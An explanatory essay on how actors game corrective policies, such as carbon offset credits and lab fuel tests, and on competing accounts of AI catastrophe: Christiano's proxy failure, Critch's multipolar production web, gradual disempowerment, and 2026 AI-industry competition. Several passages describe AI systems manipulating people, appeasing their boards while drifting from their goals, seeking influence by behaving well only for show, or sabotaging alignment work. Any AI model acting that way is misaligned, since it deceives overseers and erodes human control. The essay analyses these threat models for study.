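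Calel may have been too pessimistic about the board, which suspended the crediting method, and the scheme refused credits to new HCFC-22 factories throughout. Where a board could not commit itself, Calel preferred Schneider's alternative, an international fund that would pay for incinerators directly. An incinerator cost about $13.6 million, so 19 would have cost roughly $260 million plus running costs. The 19 projects received credits for 540 million tonnes, which would be worth $5.4 billion at $10 a tonne. A factory with a free incinerator also gains nothing by making more waste. But governments would have to pay for the fund, whereas credits attract private buyers.

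### Cars that do well in the laboratory

The European Union's rules on car emissions relied on fuel consumption in a laboratory test. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) compared the test results with the fuel cars used on the road. Their data, described in an earlier summary (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019), followed more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands over 12 years. Before 2007, when no European policy depended directly on the test, the gap between the laboratory and the road was small and fairly stable. For cars of the 2014 model year, it averaged more than 50%. About 65% of the measured improvement in fuel economy since the policies began did not occur on the road.

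Buyers use the same ratings to choose a car, so gaming the ratings harms them when there is no rule to meet. A misleading rating leads some people to buy the wrong car, and it lets the maker charge more for an improvement that does not exist.

Gaming a strict rule can leave buyers better off. Meeting the rule honestly is expensive, and buyers bear part of the cost through higher prices or cars they like less. Gaming lowers that cost. Suppose honest compliance would leave a buyer €1,000 worse off, and gaming removes €600 of that loss but leads to a mistaken choice that costs €60. The buyer is €540 better off than under honest compliance, even if they never discover the deception. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the European car market, over a wide range of assumptions, gaming's effect on prices was about ten times as large as the harm from mistaken choices.

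This calculation leaves out the climate. Reynaert and Sallee value the gap between apparent and actual emission cuts at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, assuming that each tonne of carbon does $40 of damage and that the Dutch results apply across Europe. Car makers and buyers can both gain while the climate damage falls back on the people the rule was meant to protect. The rule also roughly tripled what a single maker could gain by gaming while its rivals stayed honest, which strengthened the competitive pressure to cheat.

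### Compared with no correction

These failures might suggest that a flawed correction is useless. But the alternative is often the uncorrected problem, and on the pasture even a badly wrong tax is much better than none:

| Rule for five herders | Total herd | Total yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2,000 |
| Tax of 24, half the right amount | 80 | 3,200 |
| Tax of 48 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Tax of 72, half as much again | 40 | 3,200 |
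| Quota of 12 each, with the larger breed | equivalent to 90 | 2,700 |

A tax set 50% too high or too low still recovers three-quarters of the loss, and the gamed quota recovers 44%. If 65% of the measured improvement in European cars was false, about a third was real, although some of that might have happened without the rules. A government that knows the size of the gap between measured and real improvement can also tighten the standard to allow for it.

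The credits for HFC-23 are harder to judge. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) point out in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that the caps stayed at the levels of the early 2000s while demand for the refrigerant grew, so factories also burned some gas without receiving credits for it. They compared these uncredited cuts with the excess credits at 12 projects in China and Mexico, using three estimates of what the factories would have emitted without the scheme. The amounts are in tonnes of HFC-23, for 2006 to 2013.

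| Emissions without the scheme | Excess credits | Uncredited cuts | Net change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Middle | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

They think the two errors probably roughly cancelled out. If so, the scheme let buyers meet their targets more cheaply without making the climate worse, which is all that credit trading is meant to do. But the middle estimate depends on a growth rate suggested by one expert, and the range is far too wide to settle the question. The low estimate assumes that factories would have begun installing incinerators from 2005 anyway, but Munnings and colleagues knew of none in developing countries that had done so outside the scheme. All three estimates start from each factory's emissions in 2002, so they may be too high if the factories would have learned to waste less.

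In Russia, a correction without caps probably did more harm than having no scheme for those gases, partly because it paid for reductions instead of charging for damage. Suppose the authority on the pasture pays herders 48 for each animal they remove from a starting herd of 20. A herder does best by keeping 12, as under the tax, and receives 384 for removing the other 8. But a herder who convinces the authority that the starting herd was 30 receives 864. Under a tax, a herder who overstated the herd by ten animals would pay an extra 480.

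The HCFC-22 factories had a similar opportunity. The scheme for HFC-23 became public in 2003, but regulators set each factory's caps using figures up to the end of 2004. Munnings and colleagues cite evidence that factories increased their emissions while the increase could still count towards their caps.

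## Which account explains harm from many AI systems

Limits on cattle can save a pasture and a better measure can improve a school, but neither remedy does much for the other problem. People who fear that AI systems will do great harm therefore need to know which problem to expect. Some expect AI systems to pursue goals their users do not want. Others expect competition to cause the harm even if every system does roughly what its user asks.

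### Aligned with whom

AI researchers call a system "aligned" if it pursues the goals people want it to pursue. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) pointed out that this definition doesn't specify which people. A system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals take into account everyone it affects.

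One example is Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. The system also increases political polarisation. Whether direct alignment has failed depends on what Mark wants, even though the software and the harm are the same either way. If Mark finds out and carries on, direct alignment has succeeded and social alignment has failed. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed too, because the goal Mark gave the system was too narrow.

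An AI system can harm somebody and still be socially aligned. When one of two rival companies improves its AI system, it takes customers from the other, but Korinek and Balwit still count the system as aligned if it obeys the law and the competition benefits consumers. They accept that people disagree about many choices, and that no voting rule short of dictatorship can reliably turn everyone's preferences into one complete ranking. They therefore ask only that a system respect the rankings on which people generally agree. Few people would dispute that survival is better than extinction, so these problems hardly affect the worst cases.

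A tragedy of the commons can happen without any failure of direct alignment. If each of the five herders on the model pasture had an AI system that faithfully maximised that herder's income, the herders would still overgraze it. Researchers disagree about whether a disaster could happen this way, or whether systems that served their principals so well would find a way to avoid it.

### Two stories about losing control

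Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the proxy account in *What failure looks like* (2019). A machine can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to judge whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that quickly. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. Companies would raise profits by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them.

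For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct, and they would need more machines to do it, again trained on something easy to measure. Christiano also describes a more abrupt danger. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only because good behaviour gains them more of it. Such a system would be using a high score to gain influence rather than over-optimising its proxy.

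Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, put competition at the centre in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In its main story, companies adopt software that automates management. Those that hesitate fall behind, so nearly all automate. They begin to trade mostly with one another in a "production web", and goods become very cheap. The companies' boards can no longer tell whether the machines are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web too much to shut it down. It gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

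Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating instead of dropping out, and it ends the same way each time. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where the others keep going if one person wanders off and it hardly matters who leads. Correcting one company or one AI system might change little. Critch wants to give the systems better goals, but also to reduce the pressure to produce and to find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

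Each story includes part of the other's explanation. In Christiano's, a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily, which gives other countries a reason not to slow down. In Critch's, the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that training has shaped to produce good business results, and that sounds very much like a proxy.

### The argument under Critch's post

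Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, replied that the systems in the story were simply misaligned with their own users. Christiano agreed, and asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would maximise production. He argued that an aligned company would also automate everything and produce as efficiently as it could, but would give the proceeds to its shareholders, who would presumably spend some of the money on staying alive. If disaster were approaching, an aligned AI chief executive would surely tell the board.

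Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, the board and the AI chief executive meet regularly so that the board can make corrections. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cuts them back, although the AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back meetings. In Critch's view, the companies chase profit in a tragedy of the commons because they have failed to agree on anything better.

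If an AI system keeps its board content from day to day but drifts away from what the board really wants, Christiano considers that a standard case of misalignment and exactly what alignment research is meant to prevent. His dispute with Critch is partly about the word "misaligned". Critch calls the AI slightly misaligned and blames the competition that magnifies the error, while Christiano calls it badly misaligned because of where it ends up.

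A small example separates the two causes. Suppose two companies compete, and each board can stop checking in with its AI chief executive. If only one board stops, its company takes business worth 3 from the other. If both stop, neither company gains business. Either way, a company whose board stops loses an amount m, because its AI drifts from what the board wants. Whenever m is below 3, each board does better by stopping, whatever the other does.

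| Cost of drift, m | What both boards do | Loss to each company |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Keep the check-ins | 0 |
| 2 | Drop them | 2 |
| 0.5 | Drop them | 0.5 |
| 0 | Drop them | 0 |

When m is 2, the boards are in the same position as the herders. Both lose 2, and both would gain from an agreement to keep the check-ins. The loss consists entirely of drift, so it would disappear if the systems were perfectly aligned, even if the companies competed just as hard. It would also disappear if there were no business to win, because neither board would then accept any drift.

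Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who compared Critch's story with a similar one by Christiano, reached much the same conclusion. Shah thought that failures of coordination and alignment each made such stories far more plausible, and that the stories would not be very plausible if either failure were removed. Shah guessed that technical researchers could do somewhat more good by working on alignment, but that their own interests should matter more in choosing what to work on.

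The example also shows that partial progress on alignment can do harm under competition. If the systems improve so that m falls from 5 to 2, both companies end up worse off, because the boards now trust their AI enough to stop checking it. Further progress undoes this harm. The table includes only the boards' losses. If the automated companies also pollute a river that the boards do not use, perfect direct alignment will not help the people who live beside it.

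### Could aligned systems bargain their way out?

Two boards that both lose 2 have a reason to bargain, and they would have very capable AI systems to help them. Kosoy suggested that people could leave the design of cooperative AI to systems that were aligned but not yet cooperative. Such systems would have reason to make themselves cooperative if they thought others might do the same. On this view, solving direct alignment would solve most of the cooperation problem.

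Critch doubted that the bargains would come in time. By the time a board needed one, it would already have told its AI to act too quickly for long discussions, and competition law can prevent companies from agreeing to slow down together. But an AI system that foresees disaster could warn its board well before then. Another participant noted that the United States, its allies and China account for about two-fifths of the world's output and an even larger share of its AI industry, and that they regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. A few governments with honest AI advisers might reach an agreement that thousands of companies could not.

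In the earlier experiments on cooperation, people and AI agents managed a shared resource better when they could talk, but a single newcomer with selfish instructions could spoil an agreement. A deal between companies would also need a way to check that everyone was keeping it. People in Törbel could check by counting cows, but an outsider would find it much harder to count how often a company's board overrules its AI.

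Critch also expected the parts of each society that care most about production to cooperate with their counterparts elsewhere and eventually overwhelm everyone else. Christiano asked why an American manufacturer would share its methods freely with a Chinese one, since it would lose business to firms that charged for them. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies that served their shareholders faithfully could make the same agreement, so such deals do not explain why indifference to people would be an advantage.

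### What it costs to keep human values

Competition can only eliminate everyone who cares about people if caring puts them at a serious disadvantage. Christiano thought the disadvantage was tiny. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of income and one group saves only 95%, spending the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that the group's share of the economy would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

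Even that looks too pessimistic. If the group's growth rate is lower than everyone else's by a fraction c, then after the economy has grown G-fold, the group has this fraction of its original share left:

G^(−c).

In Christiano's example, c is about 4%, so the group keeps 69% of its share. (The formula assumes that the group is a small part of the economy and that wealth grows in proportion to saving.) The result depends heavily on c:

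| How much slower the group grows | Share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 4% | 69% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 1% |

If looking after people reduces growth by 4% for those who do it, they will still own a great deal when the economy is extremely large, but if it halves their growth, competition will nearly eliminate them.

Critch accepted that the long-run cost of supporting people was tiny, but thought that ignoring human values would give a larger advantage early on, while several powers were competing to build advanced AI. This is plausible, because giving everyone today's standard of living takes most of today's output but would take only about 1% of the output of an economy 100 times larger. But an early disadvantage that then disappears reduces a group's share once and does not keep compounding. For example, a company that spends a month making its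 AI safe and then grows as fast as its rivals stays a month behind.

A month could still be fatal if the leader can use its lead to take everything. In a later debate, one participant imagined two groups, of which only the more powerful survives the week. One tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The other adds the condition that people must remain in charge, and it loses if that condition puts it at any disadvantage. The argument depends on how much speed people lose by supervising their AI systems, how long that loss continues, and whether a small lead is decisive, none of which is yet known. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between societies will end in human extinction this century, but neither he nor Christiano offered measurements of these factors.

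### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) moves the argument from companies to whole institutions. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of output pays for labour. The economy mostly serves people because it needs them as workers and customers. Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to respond to them less.

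If AI systems can do nearly all of this work, institutions will no longer need people, and those that keep them on anyway will be at a competitive disadvantage. People might then use one institution to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient", because society can drift away from human interests even while each system follows its given goals.

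This is a proxy failure in the institutions themselves. Profit and tax revenue have been tolerable proxies for human welfare partly because nobody could raise them for long without healthy, educated and reasonably willing workers. Replacing those workers with AI systems breaks that link, much as building enough windmills changes the wind and makes the forecast wrong. Competition then puts any one company or country that stops relying on the old measures at a disadvantage.

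Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, was not persuaded that everyone would lose. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few people in control. People would lose their wages, but some would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most important governments, and they would learn from truthful AI advisers if they were about to lose power. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even with technical alignment solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

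Jan Kulveit replied that holding formal power is not the same as having real power. The British government collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how it spends them. AI systems that work for a ministry might serve the ministry as an institution rather than the person at its head. The British monarchy is a good example of formal power outlasting real power, but a weaker example of people losing power without noticing, because, as another participant pointed out, English kings gave up much of their power after rebellions, and one was executed.

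Davidson also tried to construct the strongest version of the story, with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that do not seek power but do not fully serve their users either. People who use these systems get ahead and come to believe that this is how things should be. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but doubted that this halfway state could last. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment, so they would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging it. In the example of the two boards, m would soon either fall to almost nothing or rise enough to frighten the boards.

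Different people lose in each of these endings. If even the owners and rulers lose control because they could not agree to slow down, they are like herders on a ruined common. If they keep control and everyone else becomes poor and powerless, they are more like the banana growers, who got what they wanted while fishing communities were harmed. An agreement among the owners would help in the first ending, but in the second it might just make them more secure.

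All of this also assumes that technology keeps advancing while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption throughout such scenarios. But workers who lose their incomes may go on strike, riot or vote for a ban long before machines can run the economy without them.

### AI companies in 2026

AI companies already compete, so their behaviour gives some evidence about the commons account. The account fits if each company gains by pressing ahead alone, all would be better off slowing down together, and they cannot bind one another to do so.

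Some people in the industry describe it in nearly those terms. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that "without a global coordination mechanism" companies and governments would have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive pressure. A company has a motive to say this, because the claim makes its own choices look unavoidable. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for binding regulation, which would restrict Anthropic too.

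One episode shows how little a single refusal can achieve. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, although it said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns. In the pasture model, the other herders also added animals when one cut back.

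Yet OpenAI has also held back alone. In August it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if its models' abilities were outstripping safety and alignment. Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this contrast a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Astra's delay was short, and at the start of September OpenAI said that it would soon release the model broadly but would at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

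The selfish herders in the model would not hold back like this. OpenAI's restraint makes more sense if a dangerous model would also hurt the company that sells it. A model that helped criminals break into computers could bring lawsuits and new regulation, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios describes both trying to persuade investors that business was growing while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. OpenAI may therefore have delayed Astra because the risk to itself outweighed the advantage of moving first, as in the row of the table where m is 5, but with the danger coming from misuse instead of drift.

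Anthropic's refusal to pause is harder to interpret. The commons account predicts that a rival's delay is an opportunity to win customers, and in September Anthropic released updated models that addressed complaints about cost and too many refusals. But when a company delays its model because of test results, other companies have no obvious reason to wait. Anthropic may have believed that its own safeguards were good enough.

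Some people inside the industry seem less sure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after the attack on Hugging Face. The researcher Fortune quotes said that more senior employees were more worried. Competition may explain why a company carries on despite such fears, but it does not explain the fears. The same researcher said that the field still has no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Reliable methods would make racing much less dangerous, and companies could spend more time looking for them if they had no rivals.

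Delaying a release does not end the race either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2 but was using it heavily to write code and generate data. By May 2026, Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, so a strong model can help a company compete without going on sale. An unreleased model can also do damage, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. An agreement to release fewer models would therefore leave companies free to race with the ones they keep.
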